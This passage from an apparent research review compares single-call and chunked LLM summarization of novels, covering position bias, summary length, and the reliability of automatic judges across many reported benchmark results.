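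In plain merging, Llama summarized chunks of 8,000 tokens and then merged as many summaries as fitted into another 8,000. *The Customs Shed* would make fifteen chunks. The other versions also carried some of the novel's own text up to the merging steps, and the system chose that text in one of three ways:

- Extraction: a small program called MemSum picks up to 20 sentences from each chunk. Ou and Lapata trained it on 1,000 chunks of BookSum books, with summaries by the larger Llama model as examples of what matters.
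- Retrieval: Llama summarizes the chunk, and a search program uses the summary as a query to find the most similar passages of about 100 tokens.
- Citation: the system numbers the passages in the chunk, and Llama cites them after each sentence of its summary. The system keeps the passages that Llama cites most often.

The merging model then received the passages either with the chunk summaries or instead of them. With Lorne's confession, for example, it might receive a sentence reporting the confession along with his actual words, or only his words.

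PRISMA, the most informative of the five measures, compares facts instead of wording. GPT-4o mini breaks the model's summary and the reference summary into single facts, then checks which facts in each follow from the other. The score is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*), where *p* is the share of the model's facts that the reference supports and *r* is the share of the reference's facts that the model's summary supports. A summary with half its facts supported and 40 percent of the reference's facts included would score 44 out of 100. AlignScore measures how well the summary agrees with the text of the book, without using the reference.

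| Method | PRISMA, 8B | PRISMA, 70B | AlignScore, 8B | AlignScore, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 33.2 | 35.2 | 60.7 | 57.9 |
| Plain merging | 37.8 | 42.2 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Summaries and extracted sentences | 39.2 | 45.6 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| Summaries and retrieved passages | 38.4 | 44.3 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Summaries and cited passages | 34.6 | 40.8 | 55.1 | 57.0 |
| Extracted sentences only | 22.3 | 23.5 | 61.1 | 59.7 |
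| Retrieved passages only | 23.3 | 25.4 | 70.2 | 66.7 |
| Cited passages only | 20.3 | 21.8 | 71.8 | 78.4 |

With the 70-billion-parameter model, plain merging scored 7.0 points higher than a single call on PRISMA, and using extracted sentences added another 3.4. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains were 4.6 and 1.4, so most of the improvement came from merging in both cases. The smaller model with merging also scored higher than the larger model with a single call. Using cited passages lowered the score, probably because Llama had trouble citing accurately.

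Merging retrieved passages without the chunk summaries did very badly on PRISMA. Ou and Lapata read the resulting summaries and found that they dwelt on casual dialogue and descriptions of scenes. A passage covers only one event, while a chunk summary of the same length can cover several. Raising the limit on each merge from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the smaller model's score with passages alone from 23.3 to 27.9, still far below the 38.4 it reached with both passages and chunk summaries.

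The same versions scored highest on AlignScore, because a summary full of small details copied from the book agrees with the book whether or not the details matter. On this measure, plain merging scored no higher than a single call when both used the larger model, and lower when both used the smaller one. Merging evidently made the summaries cover more of what the experts had covered, without making them more faithful.

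Ou and Lapata also checked each claim in the larger model's summaries of one novel, Lucy Score's *Things We Hide from the Light*. They found 60.0 percent of the claims correct with a single call, 59.1 percent with plain merging, and 72.7 percent with summaries and extracted sentences. The last two percentages are consistent with 13 and 16 correct claims out of 22, so the apparent benefit of the extracted sentences may come from a difference of three claims about one book.

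### Character profiles from whole novels

A single call did better than chunked methods in a study of character profiles, a narrower task than plot summary. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling*, had GPT-4 Turbo describe the main character of each of 47 novels. They chose novels of under 120,000 tokens so that each would fit in the model's window, and removed prefaces, acknowledgements and authors' biographies. The chunked methods processed 3,000 tokens at a time. A complete profile could have up to 1,200 words.

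Each profile had four parts, covering the character's attributes, relationships, personality and role in events. Llama 3 70B compared each part with a profile based on SuperSummary's expert analysis and rated its accuracy from 1 to 5. On a sample of 50, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.75.

| Measure | Single call | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.66 |
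| Relationships | 3.83 | 3.62 | 3.47 |
| Events | 3.72 | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| Personality | 4.28 | 4.09 | 3.72 |
| Average | 3.95 | 3.69 | 3.62 |
| Questions about motives answered correctly (%) | 56.8 | 51.9 | 61.1 |

The single call was best on all four parts. We would expect this from the structural arguments, because a character's traits and relationships emerge from scenes throughout a novel, as Ines's resentment of her brother does.

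The last row comes from a different test, in which GPT-4 Turbo received a profile and answered multiple-choice questions about why the character had made certain decisions. Updating came first and the single call second. The percentages match 99, 92 and 84 correct answers out of 162, so updating led the single call by only seven questions, which could easily be chance. The test also has a narrow range, since on the full set of 126 novels GPT-4 Turbo answered 41 percent correctly with no profile and 63 percent with the experts' profiles.

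Yuan and colleagues found that information about events helped most with these questions. That could explain why merging, which was weakest on events, scored low, but not why the single call, which was strongest on events, came second.

The structure of some novels led the models to make errors. Hernan Diaz's *Trust* contains a novel within the novel, whose hero, Benjamin Rask, is based on another character in *Trust*, Andrew Bevel. One profile gave Bevel's traits to Rask. Another profile did not reflect the twist in *The Housemaid's Secret*, so it misidentified the man the heroine shot. Yuan and colleagues do not link these errors to particular methods.

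### Chunked systems on BookSum

*Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of incremental updating that ends with a separate call. A "worker" reads one chunk and the previous worker's summary, then writes a new summary of both. After the last chunk, a "manager" reads only the final worker's summary and turns it into the finished version. The workers and the manager are the same model with different prompts. Each call had a window of 8,000 tokens, and an average BookSum book needed about nineteen workers. The paper compares this method with Claude 3 models that could read up to 200,000 tokens in one call.

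In a parallel version, the workers read their chunks separately and the manager combined the results. On a collection of US government reports, the chain scored 26.11 on a combined ROUGE measure and the parallel version scored 16.54. But the parallel workers first had to judge whether their chunk contained anything useful, an instruction that suits answering a question better than summarizing a whole text.

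*NexusSum* tests its system on 17 BookSum books with Mistral Large (123 billion parameters). The system follows the same steps as in the test on television dramas, and on BookSum it keeps compressing until another round would take the summary below 1,300 words.

The next table gives the main results for these studies and two that appeared earlier: the test of Gemini 1.5 Pro by Jayalath and colleagues, and the ROUGE tests by Xu and colleagues, at each model's best chunk size. Scores are comparable only within a row.

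| Study | Model and window in tokens | Texts | Chunk size in tokens | Measure | Single call | Chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ou and Lapata | Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 | 194 recent books | 8,000 | PRISMA | 33.2 | Merging 37.8; with extracted sentences 39.2 |
| Ou and Lapata | Llama 3.1 70B, 128,000 | The same 194 books | 8,000 | PRISMA | 35.2 | Merging 42.2; with extracted sentences 45.6 |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, 128,000 | InfiniteBench books | 8,000 | ROUGE | 0.19 | Merging 0.28 |
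| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, 128,000 | InfiniteBench books | 4,000 | ROUGE | 0.13 | Merging 0.15 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, 200,000 | BookSum | Up to 8,000 | Combined ROUGE | 12.10 | Chain of Agents 14.96 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude 3 Opus, 200,000 | BookSum | Up to 8,000 | Combined ROUGE | 14.00 | Chain of Agents 17.47 |
| *NexusSum* | Mistral Large, 128,000 | 17 BookSum books | Groups of scenes | BERTScore | 46.42 | NexusSum 70.70 |
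| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, 128,000 | 47 novels | 3,000 | Profile accuracy, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | Merging 3.69; updating 3.62 |
| Jayalath and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro, at least 1 million | 50 books | Up to 32,000 | BooookScore | 0.67 | Merging 0.51; updating 0.63 |

Chunking scored higher on every measure of how many words, meanings or facts a summary shared with a reference plot summary, while the single call scored higher when a model judged coherence or the accuracy of a profile. The studies also used different models and books, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason for this split, but any explanation of the chunked systems' lead has to account for the split.

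### Books that did not fit in the window

Some of merging's lead may come from covering every page, including endings that the single-call models did not receive. Llama 3.1 can take 128,000 tokens, so Ou and Lapata truncated longer texts, and the average book in their collection is over that limit. If *The Customs Shed* had 133,000 tokens, it would lose about its last thirteen pages, which might include Lorne's confession. The average BookSum book in *NexusSum* has 158,645 tokens, which exceeds Mistral Large's window by even more.

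Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by separating the books that fitted in Claude's window from those that did not. On the books that fitted, Claude 3 Opus scored 14.11 in a single call and 17.74 with Chain of Agents. On the longer books, it scored 13.67 and 16.68. The chunked system's lead was therefore slightly larger when the single call had the complete text. Claude 3 Sonnet's lead was slightly smaller on those books, at 2.75 points against 3.15, but clearly did not depend on truncation either. (The published single-call average for Claude 3 Haiku, 12.04, is higher than both of the figures it should lie between, so the table above omits that model.)

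Zhang and colleagues also report that Chain of Agents roughly doubled the single call's score on books of more than 400,000 tokens. At that length, the single-call model received less than half of the book, so the result is little evidence of how well it could process a whole book.

A text can also fit in the window and still be too long for the model to use well. In the lookup test by Xu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B was mostly right at 64,000 tokens but mostly wrong at 128,000. Ou and Lapata excluded books under 100,000 tokens, so they tested single-call summarization close to the length at which this model failed. Their result is good evidence against using Llama 3.1 to summarize a novel in one call, but much weaker evidence against using a model that can handle such lengths.

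### Longer summaries and higher scores

NexusSum's lead on BookSum is suspiciously large. Mistral Large scored only 19.63 on ROUGE-1 in a single call, about half the 38.79 that Kryściński and colleagues obtained in 2021 from a program that copied sentences out of the books. A fluent model could score this low if its summaries were far too short, as the published example suggests. Mistral's single-call summary of *Sense and Sensibility* has about 220 words, while NexusSum's is roughly six times as long.

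The short version also fails to mention that Edward is released from his engagement and marries Elinor, and it wrongly ends with both sisters living happily with Colonel Brandon. But even a perfect 220-word summary would match only a small part of a reference summary of more than a thousand words.

*NexusSum* provides a partial check, using 50 film scripts that average 39,808 tokens. These scripts fit easily in the context window, so truncation cannot affect the result. Mistral Large was instructed to write a certain number of words, and NexusSum compressed its summary towards the same target.

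| Target in words | Words, single call | Words, NexusSum | BERTScore, single call | BERTScore, NexusSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 453 | 670 | 56.85 | 63.59 |
| 900 | 540 | 891 | 58.18 | 65.73 |
| 1,200 | 571 | 1,385 | 58.55 | 65.21 |
| 1,500 | 592 | 1,621 | 57.75 | 62.86 |

The single-call summaries never reached 600 words, even when the prompt asked for 1,500. We can still compare summaries of similar length from different rows. Single-call summaries of 592 words scored 57.75 on average, and NexusSum summaries of 670 words scored 63.59. The chunked system led by almost six points with only slightly longer summaries, so length does not explain its whole lead. The comparison used film scripts, which are much shorter than novels, and it does not show how much of the 24-point lead on BookSum would remain if the summaries were similar in length.

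The experts who rated summaries of Korean television dramas also compared versions of similar length. To make NexusSum's summaries easier to read, the researchers added a step that rewrote them in the single call's more concise style. This also shortened them from an average of 609 words to 234, close to the single call's 219. The rewritten summaries still scored higher than the single call's for including key events (4.17 against 3.5 out of 5) and for accuracy (3.67 against 3.5). The single call scored higher for readability (4.17 against 3.67). With three dramas and three experts, these differences are only suggestive, but they are consistent with the film scores.

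Chunking tends to produce longer summaries because a model given a shorter input does not shorten its output proportionally. When NexusSum compressed intermediate summaries of about 9,700 words in pieces of 500, one round left about 4,100 words. With pieces of 5,000, it left about 900. A study that changes chunk size without controlling summary length therefore changes both.

Summary length affects *NexusSum*'s test of chunk size, which varied the size of the chunks in the compression step. On BookSum, 300-word chunks gave a BERTScore of 67.16, 4,000-word chunks gave 62.31, and the largest possible chunks gave 50.51. On a collection of television episodes, the largest chunks did better than the smallest, scoring 61.59 against 58.99. The reference summaries of those episodes average only 151 tokens. In both collections, the best chunk size was the one likely to produce summaries closer in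 length to the reference.

The prompts in *Chain of Agents* may have had a similar effect. The worker prompts included an instruction to make each summary "relatively long", while the single-call prompt did not. All the Claude outputs had the same maximum of 1,024 tokens, but their lengths could still differ below that limit. A difference of three ROUGE points could easily come from one method producing longer summaries.

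Length is less likely to explain the results of the character profile study, because the judge rated each part for accuracy instead of counting shared words, and the method with the most calls did not score highest.

### The effect of extra calls

Chunked systems also call the model many more times, which might improve a summary regardless of how the text is divided. Ou and Lapata, Yuan and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all compared chunking with a single call. A fairer test of chunking would let the unchunked model use a similar number of calls to draft a summary, check it against the book and revise it.

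Chunking can reduce the computation needed to read a book, even though it takes more calls. In a single call, the model compares each token with every earlier one, which requires about *n*²/2 comparisons for a text of *n* tokens, or 7.2 billion for *The Customs Shed*. Splitting the book into fifteen chunks of 8,000 tokens reduces the total to 480 million, because the model compares tokens only within each chunk. But chunking requires more writing, because the system produces many intermediate summaries as well as the final one.

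One experiment in *NexusSum* comes close to separating the effect of extra processing from that of chunked summarization. Mistral Large scored 54.81 when it summarized each original film script in a single call. The score rose to 57.26 when the system first rewrote the dialogue as prose, in chunks, and the model then summarized the whole rewritten script in one call. Summarizing the rewritten script in chunks raised the score to 62.12, and compressing the result raised it to 65.73. Rewriting a script requires generating far more text than summarizing it, yet it provided only 2.45 of the 10.92 points gained. Extra processing alone was therefore not enough to produce the full gain, though using it differently, such as to revise the single-call summary, might have helped more.

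Extra calls can improve a chunked system. Zhang and colleagues ran Chain of Agents five times on meeting transcripts, with the chunks in a different random order each time, and had a model choose the most reliable result. The combined ROUGE score rose from 16.77 to 17.81. The text and the basic method were the same, so the improvement came from choosing among several attempts. A single-call system could also make several attempts and choose among them.

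### Different models for different methods

Comparisons are much harder to interpret when the model and the method both change. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo's profiles averaged 3.95 in a single call and 3.69 when merged. Claude 3 Sonnet's single-call profiles averaged 3.70, so someone who compared them only with GPT-4 Turbo's merged profiles would conclude that the method makes no difference.

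In *CourtPressGER* (2025), a study of German court rulings, models with large context windows, such as GPT-4o, read each ruling whole, while smaller models summarized it in chunks and merged the results. If the large models wrote better summaries, the reason could be that they read the whole ruling or that they were better models.

Comparisons between chunked systems can have the same flaw. NexusSum's combined ROUGE score on BookSum was 18.27, higher than Chain of Agents' 17.47, but NexusSum used Mistral Large and Chain of Agents used Claude 3 Opus. When both used Claude 3 Haiku, NexusSum scored 16.46 and Chain of Agents scored 13.70. This is better evidence for NexusSum's design, provided the two studies used the same books and NexusSum's summaries were not simply longer.

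BookSum's history includes a more extreme mismatch. The 464-million-parameter model that roughly equalled OpenAI's scores in 2022 had trained on BookSum's own summaries, and other small models later trained on the same collection with whole books as input. In one of these, Unlimiformer, the attention heads search the entire input and use only the tokens they score as most relevant, which avoids comparing every pair of tokens. Another, SLED, reads a long text through a sliding window. The table gives BERTScores that *NexusSum* collects largely from earlier studies, on a different scale from OpenAI's.

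| System | Parameters | Trained on BookSum | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, single call | 123 billion | No special training | 46.42 |
| GPT-4o, single call | Not published | No special training | 47.24 |
| Unlimiformer | 139 million | Yes | 51.5 |
| SLED | 406 million | Yes | 52.4 |
| Gradient caching, by Saxena and colleagues | 406 million | Yes | 54.4 |
| NexusSum with Mistral Large | 123 billion | No special training | 70.70 |

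Unlimiformer outscored Mistral Large by five points with about 1/900 as many parameters. It is unlikely to have understood the novels better. Training on BookSum would have taught it the usual length and style of study-guide summaries, which Mistral Large had to infer from a prompt. The small models' results do show that a system can take in a whole book at once and still score higher than GPT-4o did in a single call, so reading the book in one pass was not enough to cause the large models' low scores.

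Every model in the main comparison dates from 2024, and some more recent studies have different aims. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) tests merging and updating alongside systems that search a book for passages on a particular aspect of the story. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) gives GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 the full text of books as long as *The Count of Monte Cristo* (almost 600,000 tokens) and compares the resulting summaries with ones the models write from memory. Less than a quarter of that novel would fit in one call to Llama 3.1, so its poor single-call results may not apply to models with million-token windows.

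## Experiments on input length and position

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) tested models on questions about a set of documents and changed the position of the one document that contained the answer. Models answered most accurately when that document was near the beginning or end of the input and least accurately when it was in the middle.

Summaries are harder to test this way because they draw on many parts of a text and usually reword them. To tell whether a model neglected the middle of a book, researchers first have to work out which part of the book each summary sentence came from.

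### Tracing a summary back to the text

Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, tried two methods. In the simpler one, they took every pair of adjacent words in a summary, found each place where the pair occurs in the source, and counted the matches in each twentieth of the text. Suppose a summary of *The Customs Shed* says "Lorne confesses that he burned the warehouse". The pair "the warehouse" may occur in half the chapters and "Lorne confesses" in none, so the matches do little to show where the sentence came from.

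Their other method picks source sentences one at a time, each time choosing the one that most increases the ROUGE-1 score between the selected sentences and the summary, and stops when the score no longer rises. This avoids counting every repetition of a common phrase, but it still depends on shared wording.

Shared wording is a poor guide to which chapter of a novel a summary sentence describes. In *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton et al., 2026), two experts matched the sentences of four Wikipedia plot summaries to the chapters they describe. A program that compared words, giving more weight to rare ones, scored 22 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of its matches that were right with the share of the experts' matches that it found. Language models that received the summary and one chapter at a time scored between 70 and 88. The program could choose only one chapter per sentence,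 while the experts could choose several, but this explains only part of the gap. If every sentence described two chapters and the program always found one of them, it would score 67.

### Which parts of shorter texts reach the summary

Ravaut and colleagues applied their methods to six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and ten collections of news, conversations, scientific papers, government reports and television transcripts. None of the texts were books, and even the government reports averaged about 11,000 tokens. Word pairs in the models' summaries came disproportionately from the first fifth of the text, more so than those in the human-written summaries.

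The comparison with human summaries matters because a summary can reasonably draw mostly on the opening if the most important material is there, as it often is in news. *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra, 2024) defines position bias as unfairly prioritizing some parts of the input over others, so a researcher needs some standard for how much attention each part deserves.

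Many of the longer texts did not fit in the models' context windows. When Ravaut and colleagues counted only the text that a model had received, the first and last tenths of that text supplied far more of the summary than the other tenths. The pattern was clearest for medical papers and television transcripts.

They then controlled the position directly by placing one relevant document among four or six irrelevant ones. They labelled each document as relevant or irrelevant and told the model to summarize only the relevant one. Summaries got worse when that document was neither first nor last. GPT-3.5's summaries remained coherent in every position, but were less informative and less faithful to the document when it was in the middle.

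Text in the middle of the input still affected the models' summaries. On one news collection, Mistral 7B scored as well with only the first and last articles as with all five. When the researchers put three unrelated articles between those two, its average score fell by about a fifth.

### Faithfulness by position

A model can use material from the middle of a text and still misreport it. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024) tested for this with MiniCheck, a program that judges whether a passage supports a sentence. They scored each summary sentence against every document in the input and assigned it to the document that supported it best. A five-sentence summary therefore counts as fully faithful if each sentence accurately describes a different document.

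This procedure would be less suitable for a novel, because a sentence such as "Ines forgives her brother after learning that Lorne set the fire" may combine information from two chapters, neither of which supports the whole sentence.

On four collections of news and scientific papers, summary sentences about the middle documents were generally less faithful than those about the first or last. On the longest inputs, which contained 100 documents and about 88,000 words, GPT-4o and Claude Opus also did worse on the middle documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro did better on the middle than at either end, though its summaries were less faithful overall.

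Wan and colleagues also rearranged the inputs for GPT-4o, placing the documents or sections most similar to a reference summary at the beginning, middle or end. The table gives the faithfulness scores out of 100.

| Input | Original order | Important parts first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of arXiv papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Sections of medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
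| News articles | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Related scientific papers | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| 100 documents | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The middle was the worst position in only two of the five collections, and for sections of papers it was the best by a small margin. Position mattered most for the longest inputs, where GPT-4o scored 21.9 points higher with the important documents at the end than at the beginning. Wan and colleagues suggest that models give more weight to the end as the input grows.

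They tested this by starting with one document and adding the others one at a time. For both kinds of scientific paper, faithfulness fell at first and then recovered, which they interpret as the model switching its focus to the later sections. Part of the recovery may come from the measure, which counts a sentence as faithful if any one document supports it, so each added document gives a sentence another chance to be counted as faithful.

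### Chunking as a remedy

If models have trouble with the middle of a long input, giving them shorter pieces might help. To test this, Ravaut and colleagues assembled 225 texts, averaging about 11,300 tokens, whose important material began at least 1,200 words from the start. The models summarized the texts in chunks of 1,500 words, both by merging and by updating. The table gives the ROUGE-2 scores.

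| Model | Context window in tokens | Single call | Merging | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,000 | 10.96 | 11.33 | 12.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4,000 | 11.07 | 10.24 | 11.90 |
| XGen 7B | 8,000 | 8.92 | 9.87 | 9.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 8,000 | 7.16 | 10.78 | 10.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16,000 | 12.33 | 8.59 | 12.04 |

Chunking helped Mistral most and did not help GPT-3.5, the only model whose window could hold an average text. The other models could not fit the end of many texts in a single call, so chunking may have helped them by letting them read the missing pages instead of by improving their use of the middle. In a separate test, Mistral's summaries also got worse when it received 8,000 tokens of a text instead of 4,000, even though both lengths fit in its window.

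The benefit also depended on the type of text. Merging and updating generally helped the open models with scientific papers, which already have separate sections, but often made their news summaries worse. Telling a model to pay attention to the middle made little difference.

Wan and colleagues found that chunking, whether by merging or updating, made GPT-4o's summaries less faithful than a single call did in all five collections they tested. Updating often kept the first document's content or replaced it with the last document's, so the middle documents were still poorly covered. But the inputs averaged less than 8,000 words, far below GPT-4o's limit, and each chunk was a single document or section of at most about 1,200 words. The result is good evidence against dividing a text that fits easily within a model's limit, but it does not show whether to divide a novel.

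### Longer inputs

More recent models accept much longer texts, but their summaries can still get worse as the input grows. *Gavel* (2026) uses a checklist of facts to compare 12 models' summaries of legal cases with human ones. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 11 points lower on cases of 512,000 tokens than on cases of 32,000, although all three accept a million tokens. GPT-5 did not follow this pattern, but it scored lower overall at every length.

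The models' main fault was leaving things out. On the longest cases, human summaries averaged about 1,200 words, while the commercial models other than GPT-5 typically wrote 500 to 800. The longer cases were also different from the shorter ones, and probably contained more to summarize. Part of the decline may therefore come from summaries that were too short for their subject, which a stricter length instruction might correct.

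The same problem affects a study of meetings. *Segment-level Tree Search for Long Meeting Document Summarization* (2026) reports that an ordinary model's summaries became less relevant as transcripts grew, while the relevance of summaries from a system that works on segments stayed stable. The segment system's summaries averaged 4.66 percent of the transcript's length. The ordinary model's were under 1 percent for transcripts of more than 10,000 tokens, but the human-written ones were also that short, averaging 0.62 percent over the whole collection. The segment system may have seemed more stable largely because its summaries were much longer.

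Some of the reported decline also depends on the measure. In *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), a study of documents with text and images, Qwen-VL-Max's ROUGE-L score fell from 0.37 on short documents to 0.23 on documents of up to 64,000 tokens, while GPT-4o's ratings of the same model's summaries stayed fairly stable. Two good summaries of a longer document may share fewer words because there is more material to choose from.

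### Finding a passage and choosing what matters

Companies often demonstrate long context windows with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model must find one known sentence in a long text. Chroma, a database company, points out that models can get near-perfect scores on this simple task and still become less reliable on others as the input grows. It found this decline in 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5.

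Retrieval can also improve with training. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a version of Mistral 7B trained on questions whose answers could appear anywhere in inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. In retrieval tests, this training greatly reduced the drop in performance on information in the middle of the input. Summarization also requires the model to recognize, without a question to guide it, that a detail such as Lorne's can of lamp oil matters.

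Stanford's *HELM Long Context* leaderboard tests both skills. Mai and Attia (2025) ran eleven models on 100 examples of each of five tasks, with inputs of up to 128,000 words. The En.MC task consists of multiple-choice questions about English novels, and the En.Sum task requires a plot summary, which is scored by ROUGE-L. Both come from InfiniteBench, which replaces the names of major characters to make memorized answers less useful. For example, the Ramsays in Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* become the Bronwyns.

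GPT-4.1 was best at answering questions, with 97 percent correct, and its summaries had a ROUGE-L score of 0.174. Llama 4 Scout answered 85 percent correctly and had the highest summary score, 0.176. The model that was best at answering questions was therefore not clearly best at matching the reference summaries. These scores do not show that the models were unable to summarize novels, because ROUGE-L scores for book summaries are usually about this low, as OpenAI's were on BookSum.

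Shortening the novels in En.Sum can also create a position effect. When a novel exceeded a model's limit, *Moment-KV* (2026) kept the beginning and end and removed the middle, so we could learn nothing about the model from a summary that skipped the middle chapters. Mai and Attia avoided this problem by excluding the longest inputs.

Retrieval scores have since risen sharply. MRCR, a harder test, hides several identical requests in a long conversation, such as requests for a riddle about cars, and the model must reproduce a particular reply. The best score on the 2025 leaderboard was 0.256 out of 1. In September 2026, *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (Xia, Xie et al.) reported 100 out of 100 for Claude Opus 5, though the two teams may have used different versions of the test.

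Xia and colleagues also tested summarization, using long documents from HELMET, a benchmark that also covers retrieval, question answering, citation and ranking, with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 5 scored 15.13, which can be compared with other models' summarization scores but not with the model's 100 for retrieval, which is on a different scale. H2S-14B, the researchers' own 14-billion-parameter model, scored 17.38 on summarization but only 66.13 on MRCR.

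H2S-14B copies out relevant passages, summarizes them, and then writes its answer. Its training directly rewarded high ROUGE-L scores on summarization tasks, so its higher score does not establish that this method produces better summaries. All the models had to finish within 4,000 tokens, including any reasoning they wrote out. When Xia and colleagues raised the limit to 16,000, Qwen3.8-27B's summarization score rose from 1.51 to 8.16 and its retrieval score from 46.89 to 97.60. A low score under the 4,000-token limit may therefore only mean that the model ran out of space.

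### The beginning, the end or both

Readers of OpenAI's summaries complained of too much emphasis on earlier material, while readers in *FABLES* complained of too much emphasis on endings. Both sets of summaries covered whole books, mostly novels, so genre alone cannot explain the difference.

Hicke and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on novels. They had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarize 150 novels that averaged 147,000 tokens. Each model summarized every novel from the full text in a single call, and also from the title and author alone. A tenth model matched the summary sentences to chapters, and the researchers compared the results with Wikipedia's plot summaries.

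On a scale where 0 is the first chapter and 1 the last, the average position was 0.54 for the human summaries and 0.56 to 0.57 for the summaries written from the full text. In a forty-chapter novel, this is a difference of about one chapter. But the average understates the difference, because the human summaries drew fairly evenly on the whole book, while many of the models' summaries concentrated on the last part.

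The strongest models did not otherwise neglect large parts of the novels. GPT-5.4 skipped 17 percent of chapters and Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 24 percent, compared with 22 percent for the human summaries. These figures include summaries written from titles alone, which generally skipped more. GPT-5.4's summaries were also about a fifth longer than the human ones, which makes it easier to mention every chapter.

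When the models had only the title and author, the average position fell to 0.53 and the emphasis on endings largely disappeared. The novels were the same, so the extra emphasis seems to come from how the models process the text, not just from the importance of endings in fiction. But summaries written from titles were vaguer, and almost a quarter of their sentences matched no chapter, which could make any emphasis harder to detect.

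Genre still matters in other comparisons. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) cites an older summarizer that scored 41.31 on ROUGE-1, and 40.08 when it used only sentence positions. This shortcut would fail on BookSum, where the material for a summary is spread through the book. A model that has learned to favour the opening of a news article may also favour the openings of other texts.

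Merging can also shift a summary's emphasis toward the ending, since it may give a short final chunk too much space, as may have happened in *FABLES*. But Hicke and colleagues found an emphasis on endings without merging, so uneven chunks are not the only cause.

Differences between models are easier to establish. Given the same novels and prompts, Llama 4 Scout favoured the beginnings, while most of the other models favoured the endings. Some models show little effect of position, at least on short inputs. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested small open models on sets of news articles, changing whether the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first. ROUGE-1 scores typically changed by less than 0.02, though a summary could shift its emphasis between articles on the same event without changing many words.

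## Whether the scores can be trusted: automatic judges and memorized books

Language models graded many of the summaries in these comparisons, and many of the books were probably in the models' training data. A judge that misses errors can hide a real difference between two methods, and a model that has memorized a novel can write a good summary without relying much on the text in its context window.

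Judging faithfulness is harder than judging coherence because the judge has to work out what happens in the book. BooookScore's judge only had to find confusing sentences in the summary, and people accepted its objections about as often as those of other people.

### Automatic judges on the FABLES claims

Kim and colleagues had readers' labels for thousands of claims, so they could test whether a model would assign the same ones. They chose seven novels of under 125,000 tokens. Readers had marked 654 of the claims about these books as faithful and 69 as unfaithful, and they left out claims with any other label. The model judged one claim at a time, either with no evidence, with the readers' own quotations, with five short passages found by a keyword search, or with the whole book.

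The table gives the judge's F1 scores for the two kinds of claim. An F1 score is lowered by both misses and false alarms. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the F1 scores.

| Judge | Evidence | F1, true claims | F1, false claims | False claims caught, of 69 | True claims rejected, of 654 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.305 | 0.167 | 55 | 534 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Annotators' quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 | 57 | 315 |
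| GPT-4 Turbo | Five retrieved passages | 0.779 | 0.249 | 41 | 219 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 | 28 | 48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 | 41 | 31 |

Claude scored 0.955 on true claims, barely above the 0.950 that a judge would get by accepting every claim without reading. Its score on false claims is more informative. Claude missed about 28 of the 69 false claims, and about 31 of the 72 claims it rejected were true. Kim and colleagues concluded that even this judge was too unreliable to use.

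GPT-4 Turbo rejected many more true claims when it was given less of the book, probably because a few short passages seldom contain all the evidence for a statement about a friendship or a theme. Claude's most common errors involved claims about something other than the story (23.1 percent), claims that depended on common sense (20.5 percent), and confusion between characters (12.8 percent).

Even an impartial judge with these error rates would make two methods look more alike than they are. If 10 percent of the claims in recursive summaries were false, and 5 percent of those in single-call summaries, Claude would reject about 10 percent of the first group and 7 percent of the second. The measured gap would be little more than half the real one.

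Judges may also differ in how well they detect a particular model's mistakes. On false claims from GPT-4 Turbo's summaries, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.109 when given the whole book, while Claude scored 0.600. Their scores were closer on Mixtral's false claims, at 0.440 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.645 for Claude. GPT-4 Turbo may have overlooked the kinds of errors it makes itself, but Kim and colleagues warn that the counts for each summarizer are small. Neither judge caught any of the few false claims in Claude's summaries.

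### True and false claims in pairs

In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of checking into a benchmark called NoCha. Readers of 67 novels, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. In an example on the NoCha website, from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*, the false claim is that a character called Nusis can work out which portal a key opens. She cannot do so in the novel, where the supposed key is actually a cure for poisoning.

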